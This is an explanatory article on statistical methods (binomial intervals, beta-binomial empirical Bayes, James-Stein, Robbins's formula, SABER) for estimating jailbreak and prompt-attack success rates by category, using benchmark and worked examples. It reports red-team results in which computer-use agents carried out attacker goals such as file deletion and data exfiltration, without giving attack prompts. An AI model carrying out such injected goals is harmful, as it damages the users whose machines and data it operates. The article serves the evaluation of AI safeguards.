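# Empirical Bayes estimates of jailbreak success rates by category, and how far the estimated prior can be trusted

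## Why success rates by category are noisy, and what shrinkage does

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find where its safeguards fail. Attacks on language models are usually jailbreaks, prompts designed to draw out responses that the model would normally refuse to give. Evaluators run many such prompts and publish success rates, usually by type of harm or type of attack. Many categories contain only a few tests, so luck accounts for a good part of the differences between their rates. Statisticians have developed empirical Bayes methods for problems like this since the 1950s. These methods use the results from all the categories to estimate how the true success rates vary, then use that estimate to adjust each category's rate.

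### From attempts to a table of rates

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. Each model received the seed prompts both unaltered and rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. An ensemble of language models then judged whether each response violated the benchmark's safety standard. The attack success rate is the share of evaluated responses to attacks that were judged violating. It was 18.65% across all models, hazards and attacks, compared with a violation rate of 11.08% for the unaltered prompts.

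A success rate can be calculated for an attack, a hazard, a model or a seed prompt, and each finer division leaves fewer responses for each rate. For the unaltered prompts, one model's rate on one hazard is based on 24 seed prompts, so changing a single verdict moves it by about four percentage points.

An *attempt* is one adversarial prompt sent to a model. A *judge*, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, scores the response as a success (1) or a failure (0). A *category* is a group of attempts that evaluators report together. If there are K categories, category i has n_i attempts and x_i successes, and its *raw rate* is x_i / n_i.

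The raw rate describes what happened in one evaluation. The *true success rate*, θ_i, is the share of attempts in category i that would succeed in the long run if evaluators kept producing prompts in the same way and used the same model settings and the same judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, draw this distinction for red-teaming in general. They treat a published success rate as an estimate of an underlying "attack success probability", and argue that anyone who compares two systems by their rates is making a claim about those probabilities.

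A category's measured success rate can differ from its true rate by chance in more than one way. Evaluators test only some of the prompts they could have written for the category, and other prompts might have given a different rate. Models also usually sample their responses at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports that an attack's success rate can drop sharply when the evaluation checks each successful prompt ten times instead of once, because some prompts had passed the single check by luck.

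The unit behind a published rate is often larger than one attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which a harmful request counts as a success if any one of several responses to it passes the judge. A 1% chance per attempt then becomes a chance of about 60% over 90 independent attempts. Such a rate estimates a *best-of-N rate*, the probability that at least one of N attempts succeeds. The small-sample arithmetic still applies unchanged, provided that n_i counts requests and not single responses.

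### Fifty cases in seven categories

A study of computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, shows how few cases a category can contain. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, attacked three such agents in 50 test cases each, with up to ten attempts per case. A case counted as a success if, in at least one attempt, the agent carried out the attacker's goal and still finished the user's own task. A program judged this by inspecting the state of the machine afterwards, which removes one common source of doubt about the verdicts. The table gives the number of successful cases, calculated from the published percentages.

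| Category | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service disruption | 4 | 4 (100%) | 3 (75%) | 3 (75%) |
| File deletion | 14 | 7 (50%) | 5 (36%) | 4 (29%) |
| File tampering | 10 | 7 (70%) | 2 (20%) | 3 (30%) |
| Permission change | 6 | 3 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (17%) |
| Data exfiltration | 10 | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| Artifact planting | 2 | 1 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (50%) |
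| Resource exhaustion | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |
| All cases | 50 | 27 (54%) | 12 (24%) | 14 (28%) |

Service disruption has the highest success rate for all three agents, but it has only four cases. Artifact planting has two, so its rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Xiong and colleagues note that one changed outcome in any of the three smallest categories moves its rate by 25 to 50 percentage points, and that reliable comparison would require more cases. They report 95% intervals for the overall rates across 50 cases (14% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.8, for instance), but give the category rates without intervals.

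Small categories are common in other evaluations too. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published set of 160 harmful prompts, with ten in each of 16 categories. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Arawjo's software for small evaluations gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items, and all seven categories above are smaller than that.

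### The binomial model and its intervals

The standard model for such counts is the binomial distribution, written x_i ~ Bin(n_i, θ_i). Under it, the probability of exactly x successes in n_i attempts is

P(x_i = x) = C(n_i, x) · θ_i^x · (1 − θ_i)^(n_i − x),

where C(n_i, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n_i attempts succeed. The model requires that attempts be independent and have the same chance of success. Prompts within a category may still differ in difficulty: if evaluators draw them at random and use each one once, the count remains binomial. Variations on a single template are another matter, because they tend to succeed or fail together, and a judge who errs changes the quantity that the counts estimate.

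From the model follows the standard error of a raw rate, the typical distance between it and the true rate:

SE = √( θ_i (1 − θ_i) / n_i ).

If a category's true success rate is 20%, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. With a hundred attempts, the standard error is 4 points. It shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so halving it takes four times as many attempts, and an evaluation with twenty categories needs that increase in each one.

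Most published error bars extend 1.96 standard errors to either side of the raw rate, with the standard error calculated by putting the raw rate into this formula in place of θ_i. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the method on small datasets. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets for each rate at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items, and counted how often an interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 items, the 95% CLT intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by resampling the observed results, also fell short.

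Error bars miss the true rate partly because the estimated standard error is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, which leaves the bar with no width. In a simulation like theirs with ten items, each of the eleven possible counts is equally likely, so two datasets in eleven produce a bar like this, which misses the true rate. Coverage therefore cannot exceed 82%. The problem is worse for well-defended models, whose low success rates produce many zeros. A category with a true rate of 5% yields no successes in ten attempts about 60% of the time.

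Better intervals can be computed from the same data. The Clopper-Pearson, or exact, interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It contains every value of θ_i that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject, and it covers the true rate at least 95% of the time. For zero successes the upper limit solves (1 − θ_i)^n = 0.025, which gives θ_i = 30.8% for n = 10. A category with a long-run success rate of 31% would therefore still produce ten straight failures about one time in forty. Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide in practice. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an improved approximation that is not centred on the raw rate. For zero successes in ten attempts, the Wilson interval's upper limit is 28%, only slightly lower than the exact interval's.

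The same reasoning applies to success rates near 100%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates lie near 0 or 1. It notes that when all N attempts succeed, the exact lower limit is 0.025^(1/N). This limit exceeds one half only when N is at least six. Service disruption succeeded in four out of four attempts on Claude Opus 4.6, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 40%. Data exfiltration succeeded in two out of ten attempts on the same agent, giving an exact interval of 3% to 56%. The two intervals overlap, even though the raw rates are 100% and 20%.

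### A running example

The example throughout is an invented evaluation with 20 categories and 10 attempts in each. Eight categories have no successes, four have one, three have two, two have three, and the remaining three have five, seven and nine. That makes 37 successes in 200 attempts, or 18.5%.

| Successes out of 10 | Number of categories | Raw rate | Normal-approximation interval (95%) | Exact interval (95%) |
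|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 1 | 4 | 10% | −9% to 29% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 20% | −5% to 45% | 3% to 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 30% | 2% to 58% | 7% to 65% |
| 5 | 1 | 50% | 19% to 81% | 19% to 81% |
| 7 | 1 | 70% | 42% to 98% | 35% to 93% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 71% to 109% | 55% to 99.7% |

The normal approximation gives some intervals with negative lower limits and one with an upper limit above 100%. For the eight categories with no successes, it gives intervals of zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly 0%. The exact intervals are valid but not very useful, because eighteen of the twenty include 20%.

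### Each category alone, or all of them together

The most obvious estimate for each category is its raw rate, which ignores the other nineteen rows of the table and requires no assumptions about how categories relate. But the raw rates spread out more than the true rates do, because sampling noise adds to any real variation. The categories at the top of the table tend to have both a high true rate and good luck for the attacker, so their raw rates are on average too high, while those at the bottom are on average too low.

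At the other extreme, an analyst can assume that all categories share one true rate and give each of them the overall 18.5%, which has a standard error under 3 percentage points. This assumption fits the example badly, so some of the differences between categories must be real. If every category had a true rate of 18.5%, we would expect two or three categories to have no successes, but the table has eight. Only about one such evaluation in a hundred would include a category with seven or more successes, but the table has two such categories.

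Chance alone can still make one category look much worse than the others. If 20 categories all have a true rate of 18.5%, there is about an 87% chance that at least one shows a raw rate of 40% or more. An evaluator who reported that category as the model's weak spot would be mistaking noise for a real difference.

Baseball is a standard example, and unlike most red-team data, it includes a good approximation to the true rates. A case study from Stan, a widely used statistical programming language, compares the batting averages of 18 major-league players after their first 45 times at bat in the 1970 season with their averages over the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from 16% to 40%, and the later ones from 20% to 35%. Roberto Clemente, who had the highest early average, fell from 40% to 35%, while Thurman Munson rose from 18% to 32%. The case study uses the term *no pooling*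 for treating each player alone, which amounts to assuming that abilities vary without limit. *Complete pooling* gives every player the same rate, here about 27%, which amounts to assuming that abilities do not vary at all. *Partial pooling* lies between the two and uses the data to set how much to pool.

### Prior, posterior mean and shrinkage

Shrinking each category's estimate part of the way toward the overall average requires a *prior*, G, which is the distribution of true success rates across categories. As a made-up example, suppose evaluators test a model on 1,000 categories, making ten attempts in each, and know the prior exactly. The true rate is 5% in 800 categories and 50% in the other 200, for an average of 14%.

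Consider the categories with two successes. About 60 of the 800 resistant categories will land there by chance, and about 9 of the 200 vulnerable ones. The average true rate in this group of 69 is (60 × 5% + 9 × 50%) / 69, or about 11%. This is the *posterior mean*: the average true rate, under the prior, among categories with the same successes and attempts. An evaluator who sees two successes in ten should therefore estimate 11% and not 20%. For a general prior that puts weight g_j on the rate t_j, the same calculation reads

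posterior mean = Σ_j g_j · t_j^(x+1) · (1 − t_j)^(n−x) / Σ_j g_j · t_j^x · (1 − t_j)^(n−x).

The factor C(n, x) appears in both sums and cancels. If the prior is continuous, integrals replace the sums.

*Shrinkage* moves an estimate from the raw rate toward a value learned from other categories. With many priors, this moves the estimate toward the overall average, but with others it can move the estimate away. In the same imaginary evaluation, about 8 resistant categories and 23 vulnerable ones have three successes, a raw rate of 30%. Their posterior mean is about 38%, which is farther from the overall average of 14%, because three successes are much more typical of the vulnerable group.

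The correction depends on the prior's shape as well as its average. If half of the categories instead have a true rate of 4% and half have a rate of 24%, the average is still 14%, but three successes in ten now give a posterior mean of about 24%, which is below the raw rate of 30%. An analyst who knew only the average of the true rates could not tell whether to adjust this category's rate up or down, let alone by how much.

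In a conventional Bayesian analysis, the analyst chooses the prior before seeing the results. Bowyer and colleagues, for example, use a uniform prior, which treats every true rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This is a reasonable default for a single evaluation when nothing else is known. But its mean is 50%, and it turns zero successes in ten attempts into an estimate of 8.3%, whatever the results in the other categories. The results from the other nineteen categories are surely relevant to the choice of prior.

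Empirical Bayes estimates the prior G from the counts of all the categories, then computes each category's posterior mean as if the estimated prior were the true one. In the running example, the eight zeros suggest that many of the true rates are low, and the counts of seven and nine suggest that a few are high. The evidence about G consists of twenty counts, each as noisy as the table of intervals indicates, and an error in the estimated prior affects all twenty adjusted rates.

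## Fitting a beta prior to the categories

An analyst with only twenty counts can make the prior easier to estimate by assuming its general form. The usual choice for success rates is the beta family, which covers quantities between 0 and 1 and has two parameters. Methods that assume a form suit evaluations with a moderate number of categories, too few to estimate the prior's whole shape. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, reviewed such methods and traced empirical Bayes estimates of a binomial rate to work by Gini in 1911.

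### The beta-binomial model

A beta distribution with parameters α and β, both positive, has the density

g(θ) = θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where the beta function B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Its mean and variance are

m = α / (α + β) and V = m(1 − m) / (α + β + 1).

The ratio of α to β determines the mean, and their sum determines how tightly the true rates cluster around it. When α and β both equal 1, the distribution is uniform. When α is below 1, the density rises without limit as the success rate approaches zero, which describes a model that resists almost every attempt in many categories.

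Suppose a category has x successes in n attempts. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density by the binomial probability of that count. Apart from factors that do not involve θ, the product is

θ^(x+α−1) · (1 − θ)^(n−x+β−1).

This is another beta distribution, with parameters α + x and β + n − x. Its mean follows from the formula above:

posterior mean = (x + α) / (n + α + β).

The prior therefore works like α extra successes and β extra failures added to every category. The uniform prior adds one of each. The same expression can be rearranged as a weighted average of the raw rate and the prior mean:

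posterior mean = [n / (n + α + β)] · (x / n) + [(α + β) / (n + α + β)] · m.

The weight on the raw rate is n / (n + α + β), where n is the number of attempts. As n grows, this weight approaches 1 and the prior matters less. A beta prior always moves an estimate toward the prior mean.

*DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for small counts when choosing which kinds of mathematics practice problem to generate for a language model in training. It shrinks each topic's rate of useful problems toward the overall rate, but treats α + β as a setting of the system instead of estimating it from the counts.

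### Estimating α and β by moments

The method of moments chooses the α and β whose predicted mean and variance match those of the observed rates. When every category has n attempts, the raw rates have mean m and variance

Var(x_i / n) = V + [m(1 − m) − V] / n.

The first term is the real variation between categories, and the second is the average sampling noise. The sample variance of the raw rates approximates the left-hand side, so the analyst can solve for V.

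In the running example, the mean raw rate is 0.185. The sample variance, with 19 as the divisor, is 0.0634, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Solving the equation gives V = 0.0537, or a standard deviation of 23 points for the true rates. Most of the spread in this table is therefore real, according to the model. The variance formula for the beta then gives

α + β = m(1 − m) / V − 1 = 0.1508 / 0.0537 − 1 ≈ 1.81,

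so α is about 0.33 and β about 1.47. The fitted prior carries the weight of fewer than two attempts, against ten real ones in each category. The raw rate gets 85% of the weight.

The adjustments are therefore modest. For ten attempts, an observed success rate of 0% becomes an estimate of 2.8%, 10% becomes 11.3% and 90% becomes 79%. The eight categories with no successes no longer have an estimate of exactly zero, which is an improvement because few evaluators would believe that no attempt could ever succeed in those categories.

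The equation can also give a negative V. This happens when the raw rates vary less than expected from binomial noise alone, and the usual remedy is to set V to zero. The estimate for every category is then the overall rate, as in complete pooling. A negative V is common when categories are few and small, and it is weak evidence that the true rates are equal.

### Categories of different sizes

If the categories contain different numbers of attempts, each has its own weight, n_i / (n_i + α + β). The table applies the prior from the running example to categories of four sizes.

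| Attempts in the category | Weight on the raw rate | Estimate if none succeed | Estimate if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 8.8% | 35.1% |
| 4 | 69% | 5.8% | 40.2% |
| 10 | 85% | 2.8% | 45.2% |
| 50 | 97% | 0.6% | 48.9% |

Unequal weights can change the order of the categories. A category with two successes in two attempts has a raw rate of 100% but a posterior mean of 61%. A category with nine successes in ten attempts has a lower raw rate, 90%, but a higher posterior mean, 79%, because it offers much more evidence of a high rate.

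The moment estimate needs a small change too. Write p_i for the raw rates, p for the overall rate and N for the total number of attempts. Then

V = [ Σ n_i (p_i − p)² − (K − 1) p(1 − p) ] / [ N − Σ n_i² / N − (K − 1) ].

With equal categories this reduces to the earlier calculation.

Both versions assume that a category's size is unrelated to its true rate. In *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, Chen and Lei (2025) point out that beta priors are straightforward when all the n_i are equal, but varying sizes in principle require a joint prior over size and rate. The assumption would not hold if red teams kept attacking wherever they found a weakness.

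### Estimating α and β by maximum likelihood

The other standard method uses the probability of each count and not only the mean and variance. Averaging the binomial probability over the beta prior gives the *beta-binomial distribution*:

P(x_i = x) = C(n_i, x) · B(x + α, n_i − x + β) / B(α, β).

The maximum likelihood estimates of α and β are the values that maximize the product of these probabilities over all K categories. No formula gives them directly, but standard software finds them quickly, and unequal n_i need no special treatment.

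Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, warn against calculating the raw rates first and then fitting a beta distribution to them, because this shortcut treats noisy rates as if they were the true ones. In the running example, the shortcut is also impossible by maximum likelihood, because the calculation takes the logarithm of every raw rate and eight of the rates are zero.

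For the running example, maximum likelihood gives α = 0.44 and β = 1.87, while the method of moments gives 0.33 and 1.47. The estimated success rates for the categories differ less between the two methods than the parameters do.

| Successes out of 10 | Raw rate | Posterior mean, moments | Posterior mean, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
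| 3 | 30% | 28.2% | 28.0% |
| 5 | 50% | 45.2% | 44.2% |
| 7 | 70% | 62.1% | 60.4% |
| 9 | 90% | 79.1% | 76.7% |

The two fits differ more near zero. The moment fit implies that about 25% of categories have true rates below 1%, while the maximum likelihood fit implies 18%. Ten attempts per category can hardly distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, so both figures depend heavily on the assumed beta shape.

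Maximum likelihood also has a minor reporting disadvantage. Its twenty posterior means average 18.6%, while the overall raw rate is 18.5%. Chen and Lei note that such a mismatch can cause trouble if a court or regulator asks why the detailed figures do not add up to the overall figure. Their method shrinks all raw rates toward the overall rate by the same proportion, so the totals always agree. They choose that proportion by estimating the average squared error directly from the binomial counts, without assuming a prior.

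### Why a biased estimate can be closer to the truth

The raw rate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of an evaluation would equal the true rate. A shrunken estimate is biased, but it varies less from one repetition to the next. An evaluator with only one set of results may reasonably care more about the size of the error than about its long-run average.

Take an estimate that puts weight w on the raw rate and 1 − w on the prior mean. For a category with true rate θ, its expected squared error is

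w² · θ(1 − θ) / n + (1 − w)² · (m − θ)².

Shrinkage reduces the first term, the variance, and introduces the second, the squared bias. For weights slightly below 1, the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises, because 1 − w² is roughly proportional to the amount of shrinkage, while the bias term is proportional to its square.

Averaging over the prior gives w²S + (1 − w)²V, where S is the average sampling variance, [m(1 − m) − V] / n. This is smallest when

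w = V / (V + S),

and the error that remains is wS. The raw rate's expected squared error is S, so the best weight saves a fraction 1 − w of it. With a beta prior, S equals V(α + β) / n. The best weight is then n / (n + α + β), exactly the weight in the posterior mean, and the expected saving is

(α + β) / (n + α + β).

Using the prior reduces the mean squared error by a proportion equal to the weight on the prior mean. In the running example, with ten attempts per category, the reduction is 15%, and the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) falls from 9.9 to 9.1 percentage points. With three attempts per category, the reduction would be 38%, and the typical error would fall from 18.0 to 14.2 points. With 100 attempts, the reduction is under 2%, which hardly justifies having to explain a prior to readers.

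These are averages over all the categories, and shrinkage makes the estimates for some categories worse. With the weight of 85%, it reduces the expected squared error for true rates between about 2% and 69% and increases it outside that range. For a category with a true rate of 90%, the typical error rises from 9.5 to 13.6 points. The method is therefore least accurate for the most vulnerable categories, which are often the reason for running the evaluation.

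The formula for w does not require a beta prior. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same balance between noise and real variation for training reasoning models, where developers must estimate each prompt's success rate from as few as four responses. The paper's practical version uses the spread of the observed averages as its estimate of the real variation. That spread also contains noise, so the method shrinks too little. When noise and real variation are equal, the weight on the overall average comes out near one third instead of one half. The moment method above avoids this by subtracting the noise first.

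The expected error of the weighted average depends only on the prior's mean and variance. Morris states a stronger result for a group of models that includes the binomial, which is that the beta is the least favourable of all priors with a given mean and variance. An analyst who assumes a beta prior with the correct mean and variance will therefore not have a larger average error than expected, although a better estimate may exist.

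The true prior can give much better estimates than a fitted beta. In the earlier example with 800 categories at 5% and 200 at 50%, a beta prior with the correct mean and variance reduces the raw rates' squared error by 21%, while the true prior reduces it by 61%. For a category with three successes in ten attempts, the estimated success rate is 27% under the beta and 38% under the true prior. Priors of other shapes can achieve some of this extra reduction if there are enough categories to estimate them.

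### Stein's result

The idea that biased estimates can be better when there are several quantities to estimate goes back to Charles Stein in the 1950s. Suppose X is a list of p independent measurements, each with normally distributed error of variance 1, and the aim is to estimate the p true values with the smallest total squared error. The obvious estimate is X itself, which has an expected total error of p. In 1961 James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, proposed

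[1 − (p − 2) / ‖X‖²] · X,

where ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared measurements. With three or more measurements, this has a smaller expected total error than X for every possible set of true values. If they are all zero, the expected total error is only 2. As the true values move away from zero the advantage fades, but it never disappears.

The result surprised statisticians because the measurements may have nothing to do with each other. It is easier to understand as empirical Bayes. If the true values come from a normal prior with mean zero and variance A, the posterior mean multiplies each measurement by 1 − 1/(A + 1). A is unknown, but *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* explains that (p − 2) / ‖X‖² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1). Substituting this estimate gives the James–Stein estimator. A later version shrinks the measurements toward their average and needs at least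 four of them.

The same chapter applies that version to the 18 baseball players. Its estimates predict the rest of the season with 72% less total squared error than the early batting averages do. Clemente's estimate drops to 29%, well below his later average of 35%. In the chapter's simulation with ten true values, nine between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4, shrinkage cut the total error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the error for the outlying value, from 1.08 to 2.04. One possible safeguard is to limit how far any estimate may move from its measurement. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate is 33%, and the group loses only about a tenth of the reduction in error.

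Stein's guarantee does not extend to success rates. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, cite a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage estimator is uniformly better than the raw rates for several binomials. *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* makes the same point for any problem with a finite number of possible outcomes. For example, if some categories have true rates of exactly 0% and the others exactly 100%, the raw rates are always right, and any movement toward the average adds error. The 15% improvement is therefore an average over a prior and is not guaranteed for any particular set of twenty true rates.

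In *Bayesians, Frequentists, and Physicists*, Efron concludes from Stein's work that priors that look uninformative can be dangerous when there are many quantities to estimate. Here, applying a uniform prior to each of the twenty categories separately raises their average estimated success rate from 18.5% to 23.8%.

### What it costs to estimate the prior

The savings so far assume that the analyst knows α and β, which cannot be estimated from a single category. Nguyen and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood then has no finite solution and that the fitted prior concentrates at the raw rate, so the "shrunken" estimate is just the raw rate. The method of moments also fails, since one count cannot determine two parameters.

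With several categories, the normal model gives a useful guide to how much of the saving is lost by estimating the prior. If all the measurements are equally noisy and the analyst estimates both the mean and the variance of the prior, Morris's formula implies that a fraction (K − 3) / K of the ideal saving remains, where K is the number of categories. This fraction is 85% for twenty categories, so a saving of 15% becomes 13%. It falls to 57% for seven categories and zero for three. These figures are only approximate when the counts of successes are small.

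Part of the added error comes from a tendency to shrink too much. The ideal weight on the prior mean is S / (S + V), which rises steeply as V approaches zero. An underestimate of V therefore increases the weight by more than an equally large overestimate reduces it, so the estimated weight is too high on average. Morris recommends multiplying the estimated weight by (K − 3) / (K − 1). In the running example, the weight on the overall rate would drop from 15.3% to 13.7%.

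The prior can be quite uncertain even with twenty categories. Feng and colleagues give a formula for the standard errors of the maximum likelihood estimates, based on the curvature of the likelihood. In the running example, the standard errors are 0.20 for α and 0.97 for β. Varying α + β by one standard error either way gives weights on the raw rate from 74% to 89%.

This problem is much worse with seven small categories, as in the results for the computer-use agents described earlier. Xiong and colleagues' counts for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash differ by at most one case in each category, but the method of moments gives α + β = 6.8 for the first agent and 37.8 for the second. Service disruption succeeded in three of four cases on both agents, yet its estimated success rate becomes 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. An evaluator could easily mistake this gap for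 a difference between the agents, although most of it comes from a few verdicts in other categories.

### Predicting best-of-N rates with SABER

The most direct use of a fitted beta prior in jailbreak evaluation has a different purpose. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, predicts how many harmful requests an attacker could get through with a large number of attempts at each. Here the single request, or query, takes the place of the category. A query with true success rate θ resists N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaged over a beta prior, the share of queries that still resist after N attempts is

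B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α) for large N,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The best-of-N rate is 1 minus this share.

The parameter α controls how quickly the share of unbroken queries falls as attempts increase. In the fitted priors for GPT-4.1-mini, one attacker has α = 0.16 and another has α = 0.37. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the still-resisting queries unbroken for the first attacker, but only 43% for the second. This explains why the second attacker, which is less successful with a single attempt, overtakes the first by the fifteenth attempt in the measurements.

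Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 queries from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They combined three automated attackers, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges into twelve set-ups. For each set-up they ran 10,000 attempts per query, enough to measure the best-of-1000 rate accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts per query, fitted α and β to them by maximum likelihood, and predicted the best-of-1000 rate. They repeated the procedure five times.

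The main reported version of SABER takes the share of queries that resisted all n sampled attempts and multiplies it by (n / N)^α. The baseline inserts each query's raw success rate as θ in 1 − (1 − θ)^N and averages the results. SABER's mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. In the hardest set-up, the measured rate was 88.6%, while SABER predicted 82.5% and the baseline predicted 67.0%.

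The baseline is inaccurate for queries with no observed successes. A query with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts. The baseline then gives it an estimated success rate of zero, even though it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The beta prior allows for queries like this by using the rest of the distribution to estimate how many queries with no observed successes have small positive rates.

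SABER's predictions were somewhat worse with fewer queries. Its mean error was 1.7 points with all 159 queries, 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. With about 800 attempts in total, the error was slightly lower for 80 queries with ten attempts each (3.0 points) than for 40 queries with twenty or 159 with five (about 3.4 to 3.5). Errors also increased when the number of attempts varied from query to query.

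The beta distribution passed the goodness-of-fit checks in nine of the twelve set-ups. This is good evidence that a fitted beta distribution can be useful in practice, at least for these two small target models and one benchmark. It is less clear whether such a fit justifies extrapolating to very low rates, because the data are least informative near zero.

SABER's success is also weak evidence that the estimates in a table of categories are accurate. SABER forecasts one number for a whole population of queries, and errors for individual queries can cancel out in that number, so a prior could predict the overall best-of-1000 rate well and still give poor estimates for particular queries. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per query, which is enough to compare shrunken and raw rates query by query, but they report errors only for the population.

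## Robbins's formula and modelling the observed counts

A fitted beta prior can be far from the true one, as the example with 800 resistant and 200 vulnerable categories showed. Herbert Robbins, who gave empirical Bayes its name, found a way to avoid choosing a shape for the prior. He pointed out in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) that for some kinds of data the posterior mean depends on the prior only through the distribution of the observations. An analyst can tabulate that distribution without knowing anything about the prior.

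### The Poisson formula

Robbins began with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts with no upper limit, such as the claims that a driver makes in a year. If a driver's long-run average is θ, the probability of x claims is e^(−θ) θ^x / x!. Multiplying this by θ gives x + 1 times the probability of x + 1 claims. The relation holds for every θ, so it survives averaging over any prior. With f(x) for the share of drivers who make x claims, it follows that

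E[θ | x] = (x + 1) · f(x + 1) / f(x).

The prior does not appear on the right-hand side, so counting drivers is enough to estimate that side. If 600 drivers made no claims and 90 made one, the estimate for a driver with no claims is 1 × 90 / 600, or 0.15 claims a year.

As the number of drivers grows, this estimate converges to the true posterior mean for each x, whatever the prior. Robbins left open whether the average error also converges to the best possible value, but it does for priors with a bounded range. *Function estimation in the empirical Bayes setting* (Kang, Polyanskiy and Teh, 2026) cites results that the total extra error over n units, compared with that of an analyst who knows the prior, grows only like (log n / log log n)², and no method can guarantee a slower rate.

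Robbins's formula can still do badly with a few hundred units. Brown, Greenshtein and Ritov (2010), in *The Poisson Compound Decision Problem Revisited*, simulated 500 units that all had a true mean of 10. The raw counts have an expected total squared error of 5,000, and Robbins's formula averaged 4,335, while an analyst who knew the prior would make no error. Shen and Wu (2022), in *Empirical Bayes estimation*, trace this kind of instability to counts that only a few units share, because the formula's ratio then has a very small numerator or denominator.

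### The binomial formula and the missing attempt

Successes in a fixed number of attempts need a different formula. Imagine n + 1 attempts in a category, and consider the event that the first n contain x successes and the last one also succeeds. The category then has x + 1 successes in total, and any of the n + 1 attempts is equally likely to be the last. The probability of the event is therefore (x + 1)/(n + 1) times f_{n+1}(x + 1), where f_n is the distribution of counts in n attempts. Dividing by f_n(x) gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after x successes in n, which is the posterior mean:

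E[θ | x, n] = ((x + 1) / (n + 1)) · f_{n+1}(x + 1) / f_n(x).

Evaluators who made ten attempts per category can tabulate f_10 but not f_11, which appears in the formula's numerator. Even an unlimited number of categories with ten attempts each would not determine f_11. Robbins's remedy is to set one attempt aside, using the first nine attempts in each category to estimate f_9 and all ten to estimate f_10. The formula then gives the posterior mean for a category with nine attempts.

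In the running example, we average over the ten ways to delete one attempt, because always deleting the last one would make the answer depend on the order of testing. A category with three successes in ten attempts then counts as 0.3 of a category with two successes in nine and 0.7 of a category with three in nine.

| Successes in nine | Average number of categories | Categories with one more success in ten | Estimated success rate |
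|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 4 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 3 | 14% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 1 | 100% |
| 7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.9 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |

The first estimate is (1/10) × 4 / 8.4. The first three estimates look reasonable, but the rest are absurd. Each estimate is the share of deleted attempts that were successes, among the categories left with that count. A category left with three successes in nine had either three or four in ten. No category in the example had four, so every deleted attempt was a failure and the estimate is 0%. For the same reason, a category left with four in nine must have had five in ten, so every deleted attempt was a success and the estimate is 100%. Empty cells in the table of counts cause all seven extreme values.

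The plausible estimates are also sensitive to small changes in the counts. If one more category had one success instead of none, the estimate for no successes in nine attempts would rise from 4.8% to 6.7%. If one fewer did, it would fall to 3.2%.

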